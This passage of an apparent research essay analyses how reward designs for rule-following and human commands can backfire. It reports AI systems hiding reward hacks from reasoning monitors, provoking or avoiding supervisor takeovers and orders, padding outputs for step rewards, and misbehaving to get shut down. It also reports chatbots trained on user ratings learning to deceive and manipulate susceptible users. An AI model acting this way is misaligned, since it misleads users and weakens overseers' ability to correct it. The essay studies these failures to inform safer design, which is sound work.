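One of his examples is a driverless tram that may exceed the speed limit only when it is behind schedule. The tram can wait at a stop to pick up extra passengers, become late, and then speed. Waiting has a value of −1 and leaving on time has a value of 0, so a tram that waits is responsible for the exception. If a fallen tree would delay the tram whatever it did, all its actions would have a value of −1 and it would not be responsible.

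The agent learns Q_D by passing back the lowest value of the signal along the path, instead of adding the values up as it would with rewards. A defeated rule produces another −1 at every step, so a sum would make an agent look more responsible simply for taking a longer route.

### Three remedies and six test cases

Alcaraz proposes three methods, each of which ranks several aims. The agent considers a lower aim only to choose between actions that are equally good on all the higher ones.

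- Lex first minimises violations, then non-compliance with rules that the agent itself defeated, and only then maximises reward.
- Lex-C adds two aims just above reward: reaching the agent's goals, and complying with rules even when they are defeated.
- Lex-O uses the same order as Lex-C but forgives some non-compliance. It does so if the agent defeated the rule while taking the best path to one of its goals, and could have complied from then on.

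Ranking obedience above delivery, as Benavoli and colleagues proposed, did not keep the delivery robot off the back route. Lex's important addition is its second aim, which takes into account how a rule came not to apply.

The six test cases involve three rules. A driverless car may use the pavement only if the road is blocked. A tram may speed only if it is late. An energy-management agent draws on a shared local pool, and may buy from the national grid only if it has consumed less than the optimal amount. That agent can deliberately take too little from the pool, buy cheap power from the grid, and store it until prices rise. The table shows whether each method, and an agent that only maximises reward, behaved acceptably by Alcaraz's standard.

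| Case | Acceptable behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road blocked, no other route | Use the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Road blocked, longer route open | Take the longer route | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Energy agent | Consume the optimal amount and buy nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Energy agent that can share with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
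| Tram at an ordinary stop | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tram at a busy stop | Wait, keep to the speed limit, and shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lex fails when an obstacle has defeated the rule but the car could still take a longer route. The car is not responsible for the obstacle, so Lex allows it to use the pavement and chooses between the routes by reward. Lex-C solves this by preferring the more compliant of two routes to the same goal. But it fails when the energy agent gives some of its share to its neighbours. The agent's own action has then defeated the rule, so Lex-C counts any purchase from the grid against it. Lex-O allows the purchase because sharing was a goal in its own right. Alcaraz accepts that people may disagree about this case, and suggests Lex-C for those who do.

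The reward-only agent is a weak baseline. In three of the six cases it breaks the rule, so punishing violations would already change its behaviour. The energy agent, though, would probably switch to taking too little from the pool and then buying legally, which Lex prevents.

Lex-O's leniency has a drawback, because it checks whether an action was the best way to reach some goal on the designer's list, but not whether the agent would have taken that action without the exception. If inspecting the back stairs were one of the delivery robot's goals, Lex-O could excuse a trip there that also avoided the supervisor. The designer has to account for this when choosing the goals.

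The six cases also have only a few states each and no randomness. The agent gets separate signals for compliance and for defeated rules, and Lex-C and Lex-O also require information about which states count as goals. Alcaraz notes that the right path may differ when outcomes are uncertain, and that the methods do not cover agents that defeat rules for one another.

Commands add a further difficulty, because the agent must know what a rule forbids to measure non-compliance. If the robot takes the back route, it never learns whether the supervisor would have stopped it, so there is no order to judge the delivery against. A designer could instead make it the robot's top priority to stay where the supervisor can give it orders, but then it might never leave the lobby.

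### Penalties for takeovers in driving

In research on self-driving cars, a person often supervises the learning agent and takes the wheel when it goes wrong. A takeover differs from an order to stop because the task continues. The person drives the car out of trouble and then hands back control, so the agent may do better than it could have alone, in which case the value gap is positive.

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, found that an agent trained on human takeovers can learn to provoke them. Their method, HACO, uses no reward from the environment. Instead, whenever the person takes over, the agent learns to value the person's action above its own. But these values measure how well the agent and the person drive together. An agent that relies on them alone may learn to head off the road whenever it is near the edge,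 because this forces the person to take over. It then fails when it has to drive without help.

HACO therefore imposes a cost on takeovers. If a is the agent's action and h is the person's, each written as a list of numbers for the controls, the cost is

C = 1 − (a · h) / (|a| |h|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two actions. The penalty is 0 if they point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. It applies only at the first step of a takeover, because the researchers assume a takeover means that the agent's action at that moment was wrong. The agent learns to expect these penalties, so they also count against the driving that leads up to a takeover.

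A fixed penalty of 1 would be simpler, but it would penalise the agent even if it had begun correcting its mistake before the person could react and grab the wheel. With the cosine, the agent loses little if its action agrees with the person's. Li and colleagues found that the fixed penalty gave worse results. However, the cosine ignores how strong an action is. If the car needs to brake hard and the agent brakes gently in a straight line, its action points in the same direction as the person's and the penalty is 0.

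Other systems use similar penalties, though not always for the same reason. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies a fixed penalty when a person intervenes. It assumes that people intervene only when the agent is behaving badly, and concludes that the agent should avoid the state where this happened. That state may well be dangerous on a road, but the same penalty would give the delivery robot a reason to avoid the lobby.

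*HAIM-DRL* (2024) and *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) both use the cosine cost, mainly to reduce the mental effort of the person supervising the car. This is reasonable because a tired supervisor reacts late, but rewarding the agent for needing less supervision is different from rewarding it for driving safely.

Suppose a car makes 20 dangerous errors in a week, and its supervisor catches 18 of them and takes over. One agent learns to make 10 errors, and she catches 9. Another still makes 20, but they are harder to notice, so she catches 9 and misses 11. If every takeover carries the same penalty, both agents have halved their penalty, but the second has become far more dangerous because the errors she misses have risen from 2 to 11.

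In *RLIF* (2023), the reward comes entirely from the expert's decisions about when to intervene, so the method needs no hand-written reward and does not depend heavily on an ideal expert. But the agent gets the same reward for an error the expert misses as it does for good behaviour.

A fall in takeovers is therefore weak evidence of safety on its own. The evidence for HACO is stronger because Li and colleagues tested the trained agents in simulated traffic that was new to the agents. They measured, among other things, how often a car reached its destination, which an agent cannot improve by hiding its errors from a supervisor. They report high safety and a large advantage over both ordinary reinforcement learning and imitation of human drivers, so in this case the penalty seems to have accompanied better driving.

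The agent also had few opportunities to avoid intervention in this setting, because a person was watching at every step of training. A safety driver on a real road may be less attentive, and an agent could learn which errors the driver tends to miss. *RLIF* leaves the safety of learning on the road under expert supervision to future research.

### Training on a model's written reasoning

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers a chance to spot misbehaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run that acted directly on this reasoning. Google looked at reward hacks, which are solutions that earn a high score without doing the task as intended. This kind of training can lead a model to hack less or to stop mentioning its hacks.

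According to figures quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If these features are a good guide to the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by about a tenth.

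The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. But in a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The pressure on the reasoning therefore probably caused the silence.

The closest parallel is with the car whose errors become harder to notice. In both cases, training responds to what an overseer can detect, so the agent can score better without behaving better. The parallel with the delivery robot is looser, because nobody was giving the model commands and training acted on the words themselves. Training may have made those words rarer without the model learning anything about who reads them.

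According to a passage of the report that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google avoids training its models directly against the monitors that read their reasoning, or using the monitors' output as a training signal. Developers can still read the reasoning, and the model gains nothing in training by leaving things out of it. The designer of the delivery robot can't use the same remedy, because without a penalty for disobedience the robot ignores the supervisor's orders.

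## Rewarding obedience, and how agents provoke easy commands

A designer can instead give the delivery robot a bonus for obeying, with no penalty for disobeying. If the robot ignores an order to stop, it still delivers the parcel and gets 10, so it obeys only when obeying is worth at least 10. An order therefore never leaves it worse off, and it has no reason to take the back route. But it prefers obeying to carrying on only if the bonus exceeds 10, and then it gains whenever somebody stops it.

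Combining a bonus with a penalty removes the incentive to provoke or avoid orders when there is only one kind of order. With a bonus of 10 and a penalty of 5, the robot gets 10 for obeying, 5 for disobeying and 10 if no order comes. It therefore obeys, and the value gap between receiving an order and not receiving one is zero. The method fails when some orders are harder than others, or when the robot can earn the bonus more than once.

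### Easy and hard orders

Suppose the supervisor gives two kinds of order. Handing over the parcel on the spot is easy and reduces the robot's return by 1 for battery use. Taking it back to the mail room is hard and reduces the return by 6. Either order prevents the delivery, and a large penalty for disobedience ensures that the robot obeys. With a flat bonus b for obeying, its return is b − 1 after an easy order and b − 6 after a hard one, compared with 10 if no order comes.

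| Flat bonus | Return after easy order | Return after hard order | Value gap, easy | Value gap, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| 13.5 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 16 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| 20 | 19 | 14 | 9 | 4 |

The two returns differ by 5 in every row because both include the same bonus. A designer who expects equal numbers of easy and hard orders might choose a bonus of 13.5, which makes the average gap zero. The robot would still gain by getting easy orders instead of hard ones. Suppose the supervisor takes the parcel herself if the robot is beside her desk, but sends the robot back to the mail room if it is across the lobby. If waiting by the desk turns half of all orders from hard to easy, waiting there is worth up to 2.5 per order.

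The incentive to provoke easy commands does not depend on an explicit bonus for obedience. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* considers an AI that already follows its users' instructions and argues that, by default, it "will forecast greater success in the eventualities where it receives easier user instructions". Any agent that values success at whatever people tell it to do therefore has a reason to prefer undemanding people. It might act on this by choosing whom to work near, or by persuading or deceiving people into giving easier instructions.

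The designer can remove the difference by rewarding the easy order with 11 and the hard one with 16, so that each leaves the robot with 10 after subtracting the battery power used. This requires a way to measure difficulty. If the reward depends on the robot's own report, the robot can report a handover as a hard order and end up with 15. A reward of 10 plus the battery power used, as recorded by a separate meter, prevents false reports but gives the robot no reason to save power.

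Giving a fixed bonus for each kind of order causes another problem. Returning a parcel might lose the robot 6 units of reward from the lobby but only 2 from the corridor outside the mail room. With a bonus of 16, the robot nets 10 if it gets the order in the lobby and 14 if it gets it in the corridor, so it gains by dawdling in the corridor until the supervisor sends it back. It is better to base the bonus on the shortest distance, on the building plan, from where the robot received the order to where it has to go. The robot can't change this figure afterwards, and it still gains by taking a short route. Some error will remain, but by the steering rule a small error does no harm as long as the robot loses enough reward by steering.

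### Earning the same bonus repeatedly

An order to stop ends the delivery, but many orders only correct the agent and let it continue. Suppose the robot gets a bonus of 2 each time it takes a wrong turn and then goes back when the supervisor tells it to. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot that earns this bonus at every step for ever collects

2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20

Delivering the parcel at once is worth only 10. The robot therefore does best by making mistakes for ever and obeying every correction.

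The loop depends on a supervisor who responds quickly. If she corrects the robot only at every third step, the bonuses are worth at most 7.4 in total, which is less than the robot gets for delivering immediately. If she corrects it at every step, delivering immediately is better only when the bonus is below 10 × (1 − γ). That threshold is 1 for a discount factor of 0.9 but only 0.1 for a factor of 0.99, so an agent with a discount factor high enough for long tasks can exploit very small bonuses. A time limit doesn't solve the problem either. With a limit of ten steps, the robot makes nine mistakes and then delivers, for a return of 16.1.

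Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found a similar loop in a small language model trained on mathematics problems. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for each reasoning step, based on a second model's estimate of whether the step was correct. They gave the correct answer a weight of 5 and the step scores a weight of 1, the same ratio as the robot's 10 and 2. The model learned to pad its solutions with short, useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. The second model gave many of these steps low but positive scores, and one padded solution earned a total of 146.

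On MATH, a standard set of mathematics problems, the trained model answered 11 per cent correctly after one pass through the training data. It had scored 25 per cent before training, and a version rewarded only for correct answers reached 31 per cent. Although the model was not following commands, the problem again came from rewarding each instance of good behaviour without limiting the number of instances.

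An agent under human supervision also provides direct evidence of provocation. Li and colleagues trained a driving agent without a cost for takeovers, and it learned to force them. When it had to drive alone, it never reached its destination. With the cosine cost, the agent succeeded in 83 per cent of tests. With a fixed penalty of 1 for a takeover, it also never reached its destination, because it stayed at the starting point.

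A stationary car doesn't need rescuing, so this looks like a way to avoid intervention, although Li and colleagues attribute it to the timing of the penalties. They ran each version without the cosine cost only once, with one person supervising, but both cars failed completely, and in the ways expected from their rewards.

### Potential-based shaping

The loop of corrected mistakes disappears if the robot loses as much by making a mistake as it gains by correcting it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out the general form of such a bonus in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, while studying reward shaping, which adds rewards to a task to help an agent learn it faster.

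Klassen (2016), a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem using a bicycle that loses 1 point at every step and gets 100 points at its goal. The designer adds 3 points for each step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back now earn 2 − 1 = 1 point together, so without discounting the bicycle earns more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had observed this in 1998, when an agent they rewarded for cycling towards a goal rode in circles around its starting point.

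The solution is to assign each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, its bonus is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the bicycle's successive positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still adds 3, but a step back subtracts 3. Going forward and back therefore gives a total reward of −2, the same as before the designer added any extra reward.

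The same holds for any path. The agent gains each state's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving, so the potentials of the states between the first and last cancel. To prove that the best policy stays the same, let Q(s, a) be the highest expected return available after taking action a in state s. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines Q produces the same kind of equation, with F added to the reward. The highest return in the new task is therefore Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action, subtracting it does not change how the actions rank. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the task, a designer cannot be sure that an added reward of any other form will leave the best policy unchanged.

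For the delivery robot, being on course could have a potential of 0 and being off course a potential of −2. With a discount factor of 0.9, a wrong turn then gives the robot a reward of −1.8. Going back one step later earns it 2, which is worth 1.8 when discounted to the time of the wrong turn. The robot still gets a reward for obeying the correction, but gains nothing from making the mistake.

The same proof shows why potential-based shaping cannot make an agent obey if it otherwise wouldn't. Suppose there is no other compliance term, and a robot gets 10 for ignoring an order to stop and delivering its parcel, but 0 for obeying. The designer gives the state "stopped as ordered" a potential of 50. The robot gains 50 by stopping but loses it when the episode ends, because the final state must have the same potential however the robot got there, so delivering the parcel is still better. If the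 designer lets the robot keep the 50, it will obey, but the reward is no longer potential-based, and the robot gets 40 more by getting somebody to stop it than by delivering the parcel.

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for several common algorithms, a learner with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that has no bonus but starts from different estimates of how good each action is. A potential that favours obedience is therefore like an initial guess that obeying is worthwhile, which experience can overturn. This is useful if obeying has the highest return but the agent rarely tries it.

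Potential-based shaping also suits long orders with several parts. In one test task in Ng and colleagues' paper, an agent had to collect four numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag. A robot told to fetch four parcels could get credit for each one in the same way, and would gain nothing by dropping a parcel and picking it up again.

Gao and colleagues used a related method to repair their language model. They changed the reward for each step to its score minus the score of the next step, so the total could not exceed the first step's score, however many steps followed. Accuracy recovered to 30.7 per cent, or 31.4 per cent when they also capped the individual scores. Subtracting a constant for each step was less reliable, since some artificially padded solutions still scored higher than the originals.

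### How people give rewards

These remedies assume that the designer writes the reward in advance. If the supervisor gives the bonuses herself, loops may depend on how she gives them. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. The path and garden formed a grid of nine tiles. Each person watched 24 dogs take one step each, which covered every possible move, and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to treats (1), with scolding at −0.5 and praise at 0.5.

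The researchers then added up the responses along a six-step loop that went partway along the path and returned through the garden. The loop earned an average of 1.20, and the total was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A dog seeking only to maximise its reward would therefore have had reason to keep repeating the loop. Most people had rewarded steps they thought were right and punished steps they thought were wrong, without making sure that the rewards and punishments around a loop cancelled out. One group of 17 tended to reward any step on the path, even one away from the house. Participants did not seem to assume that dogs ignore later rewards, since 92 per cent thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing.

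In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. The researchers scripted the dog to perform perfectly on days six and seven, then walk the loop on day eight. People rewarded the loop less than before, with an average total of 0.67, and 24 of them gave it a positive total. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, later extended the run of perfect days to seven. The loop's average total fell to 0.19, too small to distinguish from zero, although people still rewarded the individual steps along the path.

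The 2019 paper also tested dogs that learned from feedback. In one experiment, 180 people each trained a dog controlled by one of six algorithms. Four of the algorithms maximised reward, while two treated reward as evidence of which action the trainer wanted. People taught all six to stay on the path, but taught the full task only to the two that treated reward as evidence. The other four kept collecting praise on the path instead of entering the house.

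The trainers had reason to stop this, because the researchers had told them their pay depended partly on how the dog performed alone afterwards. Yet they did not reduce their rewards for steps along the path any more for these dogs than for the others. The task could be taught, since simulated trainers taught it to all six algorithms by giving a large reward only for entering the house and punishing steps backwards or into the garden.

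A supervisor who rewards each act of obedience is doing something similar to the trainers in Ho and colleagues' experiment. Virtual dogs on a small grid are very different from a workplace robot, though, and the trainers gave praise and punishment, not orders. If the robot made mistakes on purpose, the supervisor would have to notice and reduce its rewards, which the trainers failed to do. The results therefore favour algorithms that treat her praise as a label on an action, as policy shaping does.

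Provocation also works only if people react. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tested whether an agent gets more feedback by behaving worse in *How humans teach agents*. They had 79 students train agents to play Tetris by pressing one key for good moves and another for bad ones. The agents learned to predict this feedback and normally chose the move they predicted would get the best feedback. In one group, the agent chose worse moves when the student's feedback became less frequent. In a second group, it played badly at times set by someone else's feedback, and in a third it always chose the move it predicted would be best.

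Across all the students, the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they gave feedback. Agents that always tried to play well learned significantly better than the other two kinds. The researchers then looked only at students whose agents had learned to play reasonably well, because deliberate mistakes are hard to notice in an agent that always plays badly. Among these 36 students, those whose agents responded to a drop in feedback gave more feedback than those whose agents always tried to play well, but the difference was marginally significant.

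Knox and colleagues take this as a sign that bad behaviour can draw more feedback. The evidence is weak because it comes from a small group they selected by results. Bad play changed the probability of feedback little, if at all, so under the steering rule an agent would have gained little from it. But students have less reason to respond to a bad move in Tetris than a supervisor has to deal with a robot blocking her lobby. A designer should measure how people respond in the robot's workplace before relying on them to ignore bad behaviour.

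### An agent that misbehaves in order to be shut down

Rewarding shutdown above everything else is the extreme case. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose doing so deliberately, with an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. Its developers would keep it from shutting itself down until it had done useful work, for example by locking the shutdown button in a safe. If the AI learned to hack the safe, it would use this ability to switch itself off, which would alert the developers and end the danger.

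The obvious objection, which follows from Soares and colleagues' second theorem, is that such an agent has a reason to make people shut it down. Goldstein and Robinson accept that it might try. In their example, an AI that is supposed to produce cute pictures of animals produces disturbing ones until somebody turns it off. They reply that this failure is safe, because the AI ends up switched off and its developers can try again with a better design. They also suggest a slow shutdown, which would reduce the AI's computing power until it was almost off and could do nothing to speed up the process. Doing its work might then be a better way for the AI to reach shutdown than misbehaving. They think a critic could defeat the proposal only by showing that no suitable environment is possible.

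A slow shutdown deters misbehaviour only if it takes longer than the task. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 to the agent, with a discount factor of 0.9 per hour. If the agent must first work for eight hours, shutdown is worth 4.3 at the start. If misbehaving gets it switched off after one hour, misbehaving is worth 9. A shutdown that took ten hours would reduce this to 3.5, and the agent would do better to work. For a task of several months, the shutdown would also have to last for months.

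People would also have to keep to the slow procedure however badly the agent behaved. An agent that produced disturbing pictures might get a slow shutdown, but one that attacked a hospital's computers would probably get an immediate one. The agent would then gain by doing more serious harm. Goldstein and Robinson note in a footnote that if a shutdown-seeking AI tried to disempower humanity, people could always let it shut down immediately. This might well end the attempt, but it would also give the agent what it wanted. An agent that expected this response would have a reason to make the attempt.

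The reply is therefore most convincing for experiments in which the agent can do little harm before somebody stops it, because developers can learn from each failure and a shutdown limits the damage. It is much weaker for capable agents in the outside world, where a single failure could be serious. Goldstein and Robinson accept that suitable environments might be impossible for a superintelligent agent, and they suggest using shutdown-seeking agents to test a development process before building agents with other goals. This would avoid manipulation by the deployed agents, but it would also remove the tripwire. The burden of proof is on the designer, who needs evidence that a particular environment works and cannot rely on the lack of an impossibility proof.

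### When to pay the bonus

The timing and conditions of a bonus can matter as much as its size. The table shows the robot's best plan under five rules for rewarding corrected mistakes. It uses the same numbers as before: a bonus of 2, a delivery worth 10, a discount factor of 0.9 and one correction per step.

| Payment rule | Mistakes before delivery | Return |
|---|---|---|
| After each correction | Endless | 20 |
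| After each of the first three corrections | 3 | 12.7 |
| For each correction, but only on delivery | 4 or 5 | 11.8 |
| Once, on delivery, if there was at least one correction and the robot obeyed them all | 1 | 10.8 |
| Once, on delivery, if the robot disobeyed no corrections | 0 | 12 |

Capping the number of times an agent is rewarded for obeying limits how much it can gain by provoking commands, but it still has a reason to provoke them until it reaches the cap. *Res-HIL* (2026), a method for training robots to manipulate objects, caps penalties in a similar way. It penalises the steps just before a person intervenes, but only for the first few interventions in an episode, so that the penalties do not outweigh the reward for success.

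Rewarding desirable behaviour only when the task succeeds has worked better elsewhere. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, describes a model that received separate rewards for a correct answer and for certain desirable behaviours. Its total reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The guide argues that adjusting the weights of the rewards would only move the problem, and recommends rewarding the behaviours only when the answer is correct. This stops a model from earning reward through the behaviours alone. But the delivery robot can still increase its eventual reward by making mistakes first, and it would get no reward for obeying an order to abandon the delivery, because obeying makes success impossible.

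The last rule in the table removes the incentive to make mistakes because the robot gets the bonus even if it needs no correction. The rule works for corrections because the robot can still make the delivery after one. A robot that obeys an order to stop makes no delivery, so the designer would have to give the bonus without one. If that bonus is B, the robot gets B after obeying an order and 10 + B if no order comes, so the value gap is −10 and the robot takes the back route. A bonus for never disobeying is equivalent to a penalty for disobeying, with a constant added to every episode. Once the robot has disobeyed, it has already lost the bonus, so the bonus gives it no reason to obey later orders.

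If a robot is rewarded for the share of orders it obeys, later orders still affect its reward, but easy orders can make up for a hard one. Suppose the robot gets 20 points times that share, with no discounting and no other penalty. As before, if it obeys an order to return a parcel to the mail room, it loses 6 points and misses the 10 points for delivery. If this is its only order, it ends up with 14 points by obeying, or 10 by ignoring the order and delivering the parcel. But if it ignores this important order and gets people to give it three small ones, such as moving aside, which it obeys at a loss of 1 point each, it has obeyed 75 per cent of its orders and ends up with 10 + 15 − 3 = 22 points. Weighting each order by its importance would reduce this effect, provided that somebody other than the robot sets the weights.

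## Checking whether the agent can influence the person who commands it

If the robot can talk to the person who gives its orders or rates its obedience, it can try to change her mind. Falsely telling her that a parcel contains urgent medicine takes a second and uses almost no battery power, so by the steering rule the robot can expect to gain from the lie even if it rarely works.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) offer a quick check in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The designer draws an arrow from each thing to whatever it affects. The robot can gain by influencing the supervisor only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through her, to its reward. Such a chain doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because an arrow means only that an effect is possible. The incentive is harmless if her words affect the reward only through what the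 robot does next, because the robot would then influence her only to get more informative answers.

### Learning a goal or choosing one

*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function from people while trying to maximise it. In its main example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and the answer determines the child's reward function. Banking is easier, so the banker's reward function yields 10 and the doctor's yields 1.

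If the parents always agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that the child cannot change. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process uninfluenceable. Formally, there must be a rule that gives the probability of each reward function R in each possible environment μ. The agent's beliefs after a complete history h of actions and observations must then follow from what h reveals about the environment:

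P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summed over all environments μ

Now suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can choose a career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable. A process is unriggable if the agent's policy doesn't change the expected reward function, the average of the possible reward functions weighted by their probabilities. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

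Under the steering rule, the child would give up almost 9 in reward to ask the mother, because asking her raises the probability of the banker's reward function from 0 to 1 and the value gap is 9. Armstrong and colleagues add a penalty of 1 for asking her, whichever career turns out to be right. The child still asks her and gets 9 instead of 1, even though the penalty makes asking her worse under both reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice.

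An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. After this switch, there is still a probability of one half that the reward will be for a white win and one half that it will be for a black win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent gains by switching, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

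The delivery robot could do something similar. Suppose half its parcels are worth 2 and half are worth 18, and the supervisor stops half of its trips because of wrong addresses, which are unrelated to value. If the robot always obeys and gets nothing for stopping, it averages 5 per trip. If it persuades her to stop only the trips with parcels worth 2, it averages 9, although she gives as many orders as before. A designer could detect this by applying the steering rule separately to the two kinds of parcel, but not by only counting orders.

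Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents in a small grid world containing the two parents, some money and a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1. They compared a standard agent, whose reward function depended on the answers it had heard, with one that treated whatever the mother would say as the truth. The table shows how well both agents did, judged by the mother's answer.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Return it expects | Its true return | Other agent's return |
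|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, each equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Always the same, each equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The second row matters most for a compliance term. The standard agent has learned that both parents would say "doctor", but its reward function stays split evenly between banker and doctor until one of them actually says it. The agent therefore avoids the conversation, just as the delivery robot avoids the lobby.

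### The password

*Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a 2018 post by Armstrong, shows how small a change can make a process riggable. A bot guards the private part of a forum and earns reward for admitting users who have a right to enter. It treats a user as having that right if they type the password. The bot has no influence over who knows the password if it can only check passwords, or if it can also send one fixed message asking for the password. But if it can send any message, it earns the most reward by telling every user the password and then letting them in.

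A commenter on the post blamed the measure, because knowing a password is a poor substitute for having permission. Checking a list of authorised users would prevent this trick, as long as the bot cannot edit the list. A supervisor's approval has the same weakness as the password if the robot can persuade her to give it.

Limiting the robot to one fixed sentence would help but may not be enough. The child in the career example can ask only one question, yet still controls the answer by choosing whom to ask. Similarly, the robot could say its sentence to the more lenient of two supervisors, or wait until its supervisor is on the telephone.

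### Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Chatbot companies can collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users for free, which makes the ratings attractive as training data. A chatbot trained this way is rated by the person it has just been talking to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns from such ratings in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*.

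The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. In each round, it held conversations of one or two turns with users played by another language model, which also rated its replies from 1 to 10. Training then made replies like those in the best-rated sixteenth of conversations more likely and replies like those in the worst-rated sixteenth less likely. The four settings had about 128,000 opening prompts in all.

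| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy: a user describes a problem such as addiction or violent urges | Supporting the user's harmful wish | To encourage the harmful behaviour |
| Booking: the booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice: a user is unsure whether to try something harmful | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks and encourage the user |
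| Politics: a user asks a question that reveals an opinion | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

When all users rewarded such behaviour, it appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. One model told a pharmacist with a gambling problem that it was reasonable to take medicine from work and sell it. The researchers found similar effects in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters and in early tests with a different training method.

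Many people value hard truths, particularly in therapy, and would not reward bad advice, so the researchers divided the therapy users into two groups. Susceptible users, whose profiles described them as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded harmful encouragement. The rest were described as independent and rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while advising almost everyone else properly.

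Making susceptible users rarer offers little protection if the model can identify them. Suppose these users rate bad advice one point higher than good advice, and everyone else rates it one point lower. A model that cannot tell users apart gets a higher average rating from bad advice only if more than half of users are susceptible. If it can tell them apart, it gains by giving bad advice to the susceptible users, however few there are, and good advice to the rest.

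The signal that separates the groups can be arbitrary. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the profiles differed only in whether a user liked red or blue. The model learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. In another test, both groups opened with identical messages, so the model had to infer the kind of user from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 per cent of those with others.

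### Safeguards against user manipulation

Williams and colleagues first tried adding standard safety data, which contains examples of good and bad replies, to the training set. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up as much as 75 per cent of the set. But it improved the models' scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). These tests were already poor at detecting the problem. A model trained with 2 per cent susceptible users scored no differently from the original model.

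They also used a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions: a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm scale, and using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the trained model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge missed many of these cases even though it could see the failed booking and its instructions listed hidden errors as a kind of deception.

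In the therapy and politics settings, the judge removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from borderline ones that the judge let through. A designer who relies on a filter should therefore test the trained model on the kinds of conversation it was trained on, as well as checking the filtered data.

Reading the model's reasoning may not answer the question either. When the researchers asked a trained therapy model to explain its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although it was often openly willing to deceive.

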